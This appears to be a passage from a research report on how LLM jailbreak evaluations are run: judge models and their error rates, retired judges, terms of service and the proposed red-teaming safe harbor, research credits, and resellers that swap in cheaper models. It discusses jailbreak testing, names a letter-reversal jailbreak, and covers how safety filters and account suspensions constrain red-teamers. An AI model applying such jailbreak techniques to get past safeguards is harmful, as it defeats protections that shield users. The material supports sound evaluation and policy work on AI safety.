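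| Has only the general level moved? | More than 10% of anchors end up on the other side of the cutoff | Calibrate the scores on the anchors |

Zhang and Yang propose these thresholds, which they settled after seeing much of their data. The second check is also stricter than their discussion suggests. On the full pool, all three open-weight pairs fail it, including the Qwen pair, where they mainly see a change in leniency. Under the rule, GPT-5.5 needed calibration, which reduced disagreement between the two versions about the cutoff from 33% to 19% of proposals.

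Judges of harm often give only a yes or a no, so there is less to calibrate. When a new judge replaces an old one, a team can estimate how often it reverses each kind of verdict and adjust the old harmful rate to match. If the new judge overturns 10% of the "harmful" verdicts and 2% of the "harmless" ones, a harmful rate of 20% becomes 19.6%, but a rate of 2% becomes 3.8%. This adjustment is valid only if the judge behaves the same way on every tested model, which it may not. In *MultiBreak* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini's agreement with human labels (kappa) was .74 on answers from a Gemini model, but about zero on answers from two small open-weight models by DeepSeek and Alibaba.

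### Scores that outlive their judge

Rescoring requires the old answers, and keeping the old judge requires that it still exist. For closed judges, the provider decides the second point. OpenAI's shutdown dates cover most of the models that researchers used to grade harm in these studies:

| Judge | Example of its use | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| `text-moderation-007` | OpenAI's earlier moderation tool | October 27, 2025 |
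| `gpt-4-0125-preview` | A candidate judge in a 2025 thesis | March 26, 2026 |
| `gpt-4-0613` | The most accurate judge in that thesis | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, first snapshot | – | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, two later snapshots | GPT-4o graded the answers for Wan and colleagues | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | MultiBreak | January 14, 2027 |

The November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, `gpt-4-1106-preview`, appeared on OpenAI's list under both March 26 and October 23, 2026. A user reported in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the model had already stopped working in March.

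Suppose a benchmark reports attack success rates for 20 models, all graded by `gpt-4-0613`. Once that judge is retired, nobody can add a twenty-first model on the same terms. If the team saved the models' answers, it can regrade all 20 sets with a new judge, though the published numbers will change. If it saved only the scores, it has to collect new answers, and some of the tested models may have been closed models that are also no longer available. In that case, the team can never add a new model to the old ranking.

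Wan and colleagues advise researchers to report the judge's version, but in describing their own settings they identify the judge only as GPT-4o, which could mean any of three snapshots.

Researchers can keep the same open-weight judge for years so that their results remain comparable. Wan and colleagues still tested the HarmBench classifier, a version of Llama 2 from early 2024, in 2026. But a fixed judge also keeps its blind spots. If it misses fake news, it will miss it in every new model's output, and a developer whose model fails mostly on misinformation will get a misleadingly good score each time.

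### How well open-weight judges agree with people

*JailbreakBench* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 3 70B both agreed with human annotators more than 90% of the time. The team chose Llama 3 as the judge because GPT-4 was expensive and could change. The team also barred submitters from using the judge while developing their attacks or defences, so that nobody would tune a method to its judgments.

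Other teams also accepted some loss of accuracy to use a judge that anyone could rerun. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts 88% of the time and Llama Guard about 80%. The thesis still used Llama Guard, both because anyone could rerun it and because it raised the fewest false alarms.

*Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024) makes a less clear case for using the HarmBench classifier instead of GPT-4. On 100 answers, it reports 88% agreement with people for the classifier and 78% for GPT-4. But it also gives GPT-4 a false alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 7%, which would mean at least 90% agreement, so at least one of the GPT-4 figures must be wrong. The classifier missed 47% of the harmful answers, so the study's stronger argument for using it is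 that closed models are costly and can change.

By 2025, the most accurate judge was no longer necessarily a closed model. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 answers and agreed with each other on 93.4%. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, agreed with the two experts on 97.1% and 94.9% of answers, while GPT-4o, a closed model, agreed with them on 92.5% and 88.5%.

How well a judge performs depends heavily on the answers it grades. The HarmBench classifier scored 78.3% in JailbreakBench, well below JailbreakBench's own judge. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the classifier scored 88.3%, and JailbreakBench's judge came last on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The JADES method did best, with 92.3% accuracy, ahead of StrongREJECT with 89.5%.

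StrongREJECT grades harm from 0 to 1, which lets it separate a useful answer from one that agrees to help but says nothing of value. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that the fine-tuned version's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.084 overall and 0.244 on answers that people considered at least slightly harmful. The overall average is lower largely because it includes harmless answers, which are easy to grade.

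*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic result. It compared four open-weight judges with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. However, the labels cover only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the obvious refusals were missing. In the data from Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers, and leaving those out would make every judge look much worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* is good evidence that judges struggle with hard cases, but its figures are not error rates for a whole benchmark.

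### Panels and human samples

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that using a panel of judges did not help. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, and averaging their scores did not bring the result closer to the human ratings.

The study recommends two other remedies. One is to collect several flagged answers per request before declaring success. The other is to multiply the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but ignores harmful answers that the judge missed. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier flagged 33 of the 1,040 answers, a rate of 3.2%, and the annotator confirmed 27. Multiplying by precision lowers the rate to 2.6%, further from the 4.6% rate based on human labels. To correct for the missed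 answers, a team also has to divide by recall, the share of harmful answers that the judge caught (27 of 48).

Estimating recall requires people to read some of the answers that the judge labeled harmless. A random sample is inefficient when harmful answers are rare, because 100 answers at a rate of 4.6% will contain only about five. Several cheap evaluators can narrow the search. If the annotator had read only the 122 answers flagged by at least one of the eight evaluators, she would have found at least 45 of the 48 harmful ones. She would still need to read a small sample of the rest to check for harmful answers that every evaluator missed.

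### What closed judges still offer

The best argument for closed judges is that they can apply a detailed criterion without any training. GPT-4o had the highest kappa of the eight evaluators when given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no verdict. Much of that result came from the wording of the instructions, since GPT-4o's kappa ranged from .65 to .81 across four versions. An open-weight general model can also follow written criteria. A stronger model may still have an advantage when the grader needs to know whether code would run or whether a claim about a distant country is false. Wan and colleagues found these judgments hard for a human annotator.

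Some teams therefore use frontier models to check weaker judges. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to label 37,660 answers to risky questions in Chinese. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases on which they disagreed, and experts checked 20% to 80% of the answers, with a larger share checked where the models agreed less. Against these labels, none of seven open-weight judges had both the best detection rate and the fewest false alarms. The comparison assumes that the panel was right, but experts did not check 80% of its unanimous verdicts, where an error shared by all three models would be hardest to notice.

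A judge may also refuse to grade. JailbreakBench found that Llama 3 8B often refused even with a special prompt, and used the 70B model instead. With a closed judge, the provider's filters can also block the request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly because sending them harmful requests for grading often led to account suspensions.

Missing verdicts distort the attack success rate because a judge is most likely to refuse to grade the worst answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the judge refuses to grade 40 of those 100. The measured rate falls from 10% to 6% if the team's software counts missing verdicts as harmless, and to 6.25% if it drops those answers from the total. Reporting the 40 separately would show that the rate lies between 6% and 10%, and people could then grade those answers to determine the rate.

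## Terms of service and the proposal for a research safe harbor

Everyone who uses an API accepts the provider's terms, which forbid several things that safety researchers do routinely. A team may be breaking its contract if it sends harmful requests to a closed model, or sends harmful answers to a closed model for grading. In March 2024, 23 researchers asked AI developers to adopt a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith under stated rules.

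### What the contracts forbid

The relevant clauses are in OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, and the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) and *Terms of Service* (2026) of xAI, which now operates as SpaceXSI.

| Activity | What the contracts say | Ordinary study this could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | All four companies require customers to follow a usage policy; SpaceXSI's bans "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" | Sending a model 500 harmful requests to see how many it refuses |
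| Reverse engineering | All four forbid it; Google also forbids extracting the underlying data or models | Estimating a model's width from its log-probabilities, or checking whether it has memorised a novel |
| Bypassing protections | OpenAI and SpaceXSI forbid customers to bypass safety measures | Checking whether a published jailbreak still works after an update |
| Training on outputs | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid training competing models; SpaceXSI's API contract forbids training any AI system without permission | Fine-tuning a small open-weight model on a closed model's answers |
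| Multiple accounts | OpenAI forbids getting around usage limits and transferring API keys | Splitting a large experiment among students' accounts to finish before a model retires |

OpenAI's agreement dates from May 2025, and a newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such documents. In July 2026, OpenAI's terms for individual users still banned reverse engineering, bypassing safety measures and training competing models.

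The ban on training competing models is the hardest to interpret. When Li and colleagues studied bias in LLM judges, they trained small models on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini. Such a model hardly competes with GPT-4o, but if the team published its weights, some customers might use it instead of a paid API. OpenAI's terms of late 2024 removed some of the doubt by letting customers train models that mainly classify or organise data, such as a hate-speech detector. Under SpaceXSI's API contract, even that detector would need permission. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) were as broad, since they forbade customers to develop machine learning models at all.

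Researchers who send plain harmful requests and count the refusals may violate a usage policy, but they aren't bypassing safety measures. If they add a jailbreak, they also fall under the ban on bypassing those measures. SpaceXSI makes an exception for members of an official red team and people with its written consent. Anthropic's list of restrictions has no exception for academic research, and the only one in OpenAI's list concerns training on outputs.

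The usual penalty for breaking the terms of service is suspension. Anthropic can suspend customers if it reasonably believes they have broken its rules, while OpenAI can suspend them if they have actually broken its rules. Both promise to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer. SpaceXSI normally gives customers at least two business days to fix the problem, but it can block particular prompts or answers without notice.

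### Documented suspensions and reported fear

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were, what the researchers had sent or whether they got their accounts back.

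The one case they describe involves Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. His case is good evidence that a company will suspend a critic, but he was not an academic and was not testing a language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* mentions suspensions over closed judges, which are closer to academic work on language models, but it did not document individual cases.

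The evidence of self-censorship comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. The paper describes researchers who wait for someone else to publish a similar test first, study milder attacks than they would like, or share findings only with close contacts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the proposal, Longpre added that some researchers worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies.

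Nobody has measured how common this is. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who were too worried to start, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But they were campaigning for a change and were probably more likely than other researchers to have run into trouble. They also write that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. A survey that included researchers who had dropped a project and asked them why would be much better evidence.

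Longpre and colleagues cite no lawsuit by an AI developer against an academic for testing a model, and none appears to have been reported since. They argue that the risk is real because security researchers have faced claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. They also point out that when the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. However, OpenAI was defending itself against a wealthy opponent, which is different from suing a university.

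The contracts also limit the damages a developer could normally win. Anthropic caps each side's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, except for claims by third parties. OpenAI's cap is similar but does not apply to wilful misconduct, which might include a deliberate jailbreak. For a research group that spends $1,000 a year on an API, losing the account is probably a more serious threat than damages.

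### How the companies compared in 2024

Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven companies:

| Company | Bug bounty | Safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
| Google | Yes | No | No | Partial | No |
| Anthropic | No | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | No | Partial | Partial |
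| Meta | Yes | Partial | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | No | Partial |
| Cohere | No | Partial | No | No | No |

The paper's text says that Anthropic had a bug bounty, which is a reward for reporting flaws, and that Google had a safe harbor, but its table omits both. Most of the partial safe harbors covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, so they did not protect a researcher who got a chatbot to write hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

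A separate review, Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), supports the general picture. It found that all ten developers it examined published their usage rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. The two reviews are not fully independent, because some of the same Stanford researchers worked on the safe harbor proposal.

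### The legal and technical protections

Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their tests as authorised under the anti-hacking law and waive any terms of service that forbid them. It would also make no claim under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows lawsuits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that the company not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Otherwise the company could deny protection to a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

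No company can offer immunity from criminal law. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain images, whatever the purpose, so testing whether an image model can produce them would require a change in the law or a statement from prosecutors.

The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, would not restrict it merely because the results might hurt the company, and would restore wrongly suspended accounts. Researchers would have to respect privacy, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Most academics would gain more from this protection than from the legal safe harbor, because companies have suspended researchers' accounts but apparently have not sued them.

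### How universities could vouch for researchers

AI companies can't easily tell from a prompt whether the sender is a malicious user or a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted outside institutions decide who counts as a researcher. A university or a nonprofit such as EleutherAI would review its own members and give them API keys that the company could trace back to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

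An appendix to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes an alternative in which researchers register a study in advance and the company checks the registration only if a problem arises. Suppose a student plans to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people who mention self-harm. She registers her university, supervisor, API key, topic and dates. When the company's software flags her account, a reviewer checks that the university is on an agreed list, that the flagged prompts fit the topic and dates, and that she hasn't broken the rules on disclosure. The registration would not protect her if the prompts were about explosives. The company could still suspend her if it had other concerns, but it would have to contact her supervisor and explain why. She could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within about 30 days.

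This would create little work for the company when projects are honest, because it would review only the accounts its software flags. But the paper acknowledges that a company could choose to recognise only a few friendly institutions. A university held responsible for misuse might also refuse to support its riskiest projects, which may be the ones outsiders most need to do. The scheme also does little for people without an institution. Southen, the only person whose suspension the paper describes, would have needed a nonprofit to vouch for him.

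### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer instead

In January 2024, after reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues still found its scope unclear. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* states that researchers remain bound by the usage policy, and that anyone who thinks a warning or suspension was a mistake can appeal. The FAQ gives no deadline for a decision, so even a successful appeal may come too late for a researcher who loses access a week before a conference deadline or in the last month before a model is retired.

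Anthropic also does not exempt members of its research program from its usage policy, and it acts against an organisation when the rate of violations in that organisation's prompts reaches a threshold. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can instead ask that person to seek an exemption, and Anthropic labels their account accordingly if it approves the request. Researchers who study jailbreaks can also apply to Anthropic's bug bounty for model safety.

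The labels show that Anthropic can already exempt selected accounts, which is most of what a technical safe harbor requires. The main difference is who qualifies, since a researcher currently needs to know someone at the company to get an exemption. This excludes equally careful researchers without such contacts, who may be more willing to publish results the company dislikes.

Bug bounties suit the search for new jailbreaks better than they suit measurement. Much academic work measures how often a model fails, or compares failure rates between models, which takes hundreds of harmful requests. In its general policy on reporting vulnerabilities, Anthropic asks researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Under a rule like that, a researcher would have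 to stop after the first success. Anthropic also asks researchers to coordinate with it before publishing, but says it supports their right to publish.

### From the open letter to the 2026 framework

Longpre and colleagues published an open letter with the paper and reported that hundreds of researchers, practitioners and advocates had signed it. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal that Congress create a safe harbor by law and set up bug bounties for AI safety, but Congress did not do so.

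Researchers also sought protection through copyright law. The US Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions from Section 1201 every three years, and security researchers already had one. A 2023 petition asked for the same protection for people who investigate bias in generative AI, and its supporters later extended the request to other research on trustworthiness. In October 2024, the Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress followed the recommendation. The Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing an account, so the decision did not weaken the argument for a technical safe harbor, which was the strongest part of the researchers' case.

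In March 2025, Longpre and a larger group of co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which focused on what happens after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programs with legal protection at every major developer, and a shared centre to pass reports on. The centre would be useful because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. At present, a student who finds one has to look up each company's rules and contact each one separately.

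On January 20, 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, the closest thing to an industry-wide safe harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith tests of their own AI systems as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party sues them. This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but the announcement does not mention independent review or restoring suspended accounts.

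HackerOne named no company that had adopted the framework. It listed Anthropic among its customers, but a customer doesn't have to adopt the safe harbor. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment. Seven months later, SpaceXSI's new usage policy still banned jailbreaking without written consent. (The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals separately with access for outside evaluators.)

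### Attackers who pose as researchers

The main objection to a safe harbor is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The solution in software security, which has faced this problem for longer, is to judge people by what they do. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. Many companies now promise not to sue people who report flaws under their rules, and Walmart also promises not to suspend their accounts. These promises don't protect someone who breaks into a database and sells the contents, because that violates the rules.

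This argument applies equally well to the legal half of the AI proposal. A person who uses a chatbot to commit fraud has broken the law even if he calls himself a researcher, and he is unlikely to report the jailbreak he used. The threat of a lawsuit over terms of service would not deter someone already prepared to commit fraud, so the current rules mainly restrain people who use their real names and have careers to protect.

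The comparison is weaker for the technical half of the proposal. A security researcher can often demonstrate a vulnerability without stealing anything, but a successful jailbreak may produce the harmful material itself. If a model gives someone usable instructions for a biological weapon, the company can't take them back, even if it later decides that the person acted in bad faith. Suspensions also slow attackers down, because setting up each new account takes time and money. An attacker with a protected account could keep trying prompts until one worked, and could get access to such an account by posing as a researcher or stealing a university's API key.

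These are good reasons to check researchers before protecting their accounts, and to keep the most dangerous subjects out of a general safe harbor. They don't justify refusing one for studies of bias, flattery, privacy or bad medical advice, where an attacker would gain little from a protected account. A company could keep its filters on and still promise not to close a registered researcher's account for triggering them. The researcher would lose some answers but could record each block and finish the study. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much misuse a safe harbor would allow. A trial with a few universities and a limited list of topics would be a cheap way to find out.

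## Researcher access programs, and the resellers used by those left out

Researchers who accept a provider's terms still have to pay for every token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give some academics free API credits, but a standard grant pays for only a small experiment, and none of the three accepts applicants from every country. Some researchers in the excluded countries buy access from unofficial resellers. A 2026 audit found that several models sold this way did not behave like the models the resellers advertised.

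### Three credit programs

The main terms appear on the application pages of OpenAI and Anthropic and in Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, rarely more | Not stated |
| Subjects | Listed topics; others welcome | Safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Listed topics; other sciences welcome |
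| Reviews | Every three months | First Monday of each month | Monthly |
| Models | Any publicly available model | Standard models only | Gemini models |
| Time limit | 12 months, no renewal | Not stated | Not stated |
| Countries | Those where OpenAI offers its API | Those where Claude is available | Supported countries |

OpenAI particularly wants to help early-stage researchers and people with little funding, who can least afford to buy credits while they wait. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, credits arrive four to six weeks after a decision, so a student who applies in April, just after one review, may have to wait until August. If OpenAI announced in April that it would retire the model she wanted to study, the usual six months' notice would leave her about two months to do the work.

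Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It replies only to successful applicants and does not explain rejections. It advises large research programs to apply once and share the credits, so ten people on a standard grant would have $100 each. The grant does not cover nonpublic models, which Anthropic reserves for very few partners who test them before release.

Google also raises rate limits for successful applicants, which helps with large experiments. Its page once recommended fine-tuning and log-probabilities as research tools, but a June 2026 copy of the page, Tech Dev Notes' *pages/gemini-for-research.txt* (2026), mentions neither.

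Google's cloud business offers separate research credits, open to applicants from any academic field. Under Google's *Application guidelines*, applicants submit a proposal and a cost estimate and usually get a decision within six to eight weeks. The credits last a year and pay for cloud products, including rented computing power, so a team could use them to run an open-weight model.

### What $1,000 buys

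Suppose a model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A team sends it 400 prompts, samples 20 answers to each, and uses the same model to grade all 8,000 answers. Each prompt is 1,000 tokens long and each answer is 2,000. Each grading call uses 3,500 input tokens (the prompt, the answer and the grading instruction) and 300 output tokens.

| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
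|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the answers | 8 million | 16 million | $352 |
| Grading them | 28 million | 2.4 million | $160 |
| One condition | 36 million | 18.4 million | $512 |

Most experiments compare at least two conditions, such as the same prompts with and without a jailbreak. Two conditions cost $1,024, slightly more than the whole grant, which leaves nothing for a pilot study or for extra tests that reviewers request.

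OpenAI also charges for hidden reasoning. If the model wrote 6,000 reasoning tokens before each answer, a single condition would cost another $960.

The grant would cover more conditions with a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in December 2025. At those prices, one condition would cost $229, and the grant would cover four. The team could also keep the expensive model as its subject and use a cheaper one as the judge. GPT-5 mini, at $0.25 and $2, would have graded one condition for about $12, though the team would first have to check its grades against human labels.

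Sampling each prompt 10 times instead of 20 would halve the cost, but for a prompt that the model refuses half the time, it would raise the typical error in the estimated refusal rate from 11 percentage points to 16. The error in the average over all 400 prompts would remain small, so the loss of precision would most affect studies of rare failures or individual prompts.

### Using a model and studying it

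OpenAI has a much larger program for academics who want to use its models in their work. It launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers in July 2026, with 10,000 places that summer and a plan to reach 100,000 people through 2027, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Within two weeks, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications for teams totaling up to 65,000 people, and decided to fill the first 10,000 places by lottery.

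In November, OpenAI doubled its target to 200,000 and offered 50,000 new grants, first come, first served, according to its *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. Each new grant is smaller. The first teams had up to five members and usage limits like those of ChatGPT Pro, while new teams get three places on the cheaper Plus plan.

Faculty members and postdoctoral researchers can apply if they have recently published in the natural sciences, mathematics, engineering or computer science, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Students can join a team only by invitation, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

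OpenAI's program of free ChatGPT access for academic researchers provides no API credits, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers*. A biologist can use the program to debug the code that analyses her data. But a researcher measuring how often ChatGPT gives biologists faulty code needs the API, because she has to send the same requests many times to a fixed version of the model with known settings. She could still use ChatGPT to write her experiment's software.

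OpenAI can study how scientists work with its model. Its economists analysed more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 participants in the pilot and surveyed 251 of them, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year*. Respondents estimated that the same work would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI. This is weak evidence that AI saved time, because it relies on the guesses of people who had applied for a free product. The messages would be more informative, but OpenAI says it will publish findings from such data only in aggregate.

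OpenAI also has a commercial reason to be generous. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) notes that colleagues of the first users may follow them and buy subscriptions or API access. The program is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science through 2027. A thousand research grants of $1,000 each would cost 0.4% of that sum, even with tokens counted at full retail price.

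OpenAI (2026) announced a safety research fellowship that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and a mentor from OpenAI, and should produce a substantial piece of work such as a paper or a dataset. Priority areas include safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of agents. The fellowship offers far more support than a $1,000 grant, but it doesn't include access to OpenAI's internal systems, so fellows who want to study a model's activations have to use their computing support to run an open-weight model.

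### Independence from the company under study

A company that gives researchers API credits decides which studies of its own products to support. Public funders also choose topics, but they rarely sell the products they fund research on.

OpenAI's preferences are unclear because it has published two different lists of research topics. The one on its application site includes interpretability and robustness. The one on its main website omits both and adds economic impacts, human-AI interaction and work with images, audio and video. Both lists include red-teaming, so OpenAI does invite people to look for faults. The interpretability topic covers how models work mechanistically, but API credits don't give researchers the activations they need to study that. Anthropic's list is narrower, so a sociologist who wanted to study how Claude affects students' writing would probably have to pay for her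 own tokens.

OpenAI asks applicants to read its publication rules, which its *Business Terms* (2023) made part of the API contract. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its models and does not require researchers to submit drafts for approval, but asks them to report safety and security problems immediately. For papers on security or misuse, it says it "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users". That could mean only fixing the flaw, but the policy gives no examples, and a cautious researcher might worry about losing her account.

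There is some evidence that credits do not secure favourable results for the company that gives them. OpenAI gave free credits to the team that discovered emergent misalignment, and the team published the finding even though it reflected poorly on GPT-4o. Google's program page features researchers who test whether pop-up windows distract Gemini when it operates a computer. But these projects all won support, and Google chose which ones to display. There is no public record of proposals that companies turned down or that researchers softened before applying.

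There seems to be no reported case of a company withdrawing credits because of an unwelcome finding, though Google's terms let it remove credits at its discretion. Because Anthropic does not explain rejections, an applicant who has criticised the company cannot tell whether the criticism counted against her. Researchers with other funds can buy tokens like any customer, so the problem matters most to those without funds and to fellows, who also depend on the company for their income and their mentor.

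The lottery for ChatGPT places suggests a partial remedy. A company could check that research proposals are eligible and then draw the winners at random, which would give it less room to favour friendly proposals. It would also lose the chance to pick the best ones, but that is a small loss when each grant is worth $1,000.

### Why some researchers use resellers

Research credits don't help researchers in countries where the provider doesn't offer access. OpenAI does not offer direct API access in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support. Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs* exclude residents of countries under a US embargo. Zhang and colleagues say the companies limit access by region for legal and security reasons. They also note that many papers at leading AI conferences come from China, so many researchers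 compete for publication without official access to models that their field treats as standard.

Researchers left out of these programs can turn to resellers that run shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to a named closed model. The customer replaces the official web address in her program with the reseller's, keeps the model name and pays the reseller. Zhang and colleagues counted a service as a shadow API only if it sold access under its own credentials, got around regional limits and did not disclose where its answers came from. They therefore left out Microsoft's Azure and OpenRouter.

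To find these services, the researchers started with papers with public code from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Ninety-two of these projects called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other code containing the shadow APIs' web addresses, checked that code for more shadow APIs, and repeated the search until they found nothing new.

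Zhang and colleagues found 17 services in the code of 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. The true number of papers is probably higher, because the search could not find papers without public code or services that none of the known projects used. But an address in a paper's code does not prove that the published results came from that service. They did not rerun any of the studies, and they withheld the titles to protect the authors, so their audit does not show that any particular finding is wrong.

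Low prices only partly explain why people use resellers. In December 2025, one popular reseller, labeled E in the audit, sold GPT-5 for 29% less than OpenAI, but reseller A charged the official price and reseller H charged 9% more. Customers of H presumably paid extra because they could not buy from OpenAI at all or could not use the payment methods it accepts. Sixteen of the 17 services accepted the Chinese payment systems Alipay or WeChat Pay.

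These resellers are risky suppliers for a research project. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 closed before the audit ended. Reseller E drew on more than 54 suppliers and openly described some of its offers as reverse-engineered, distilled or reduced in ability. A laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university ran another service, which listed the source of some of its models as unknown.

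### What the audit measured

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues bought access to eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models from each of the resellers A, E and H, for a total of 24 endpoints. They sent the same questions three times to each endpoint and to the model's official API.

The largest gap came from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers, a loss of up to 47.21 percentage points. One question concerned a woman in labour with heavy bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that is not equipped for high-risk pregnancies. In all three runs, the official model gave the correct answer, which was to treat her and transfer her after a written request. All three resellers' versions answered each time that the hospital should transfer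 her only if the benefits outweigh the risks.

Other endpoints did much better. The resellers' GPT-5 mini and OpenAI's were both right or both wrong on 92% to 95% of the medical questions. On mathematics and science questions, reseller E averaged only 2.64 points below the official APIs. But reseller A's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below the official API on competition mathematics.

Using a reseller can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to grade the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. Under a jailbreak that reverses the letters of a request, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. A team that relied on a reseller would have reported that Google's model was safer than it is. In another test, GPT-5 mini scored 0.05 through reseller A and 0.01 through OpenAI. That test had only 50 requests, so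 two fully harmful answers would be enough to produce the fivefold difference.

### How far to trust the fingerprints

Zhang and colleagues used fingerprinting software to identify which model was answering, since lower scores cannot show this. The software compares a model's replies to chosen questions with those of 60 known models and reports the closest match. It correctly identified all eight models on their official APIs. Of the 24 reseller endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the right model unusually poorly.

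| Model on sale | Reseller | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A, E | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model |
| GPT-4o mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A, H | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason first |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | An older DeepSeek model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A, E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
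| GPT-4o mini | A | GPT-4o |
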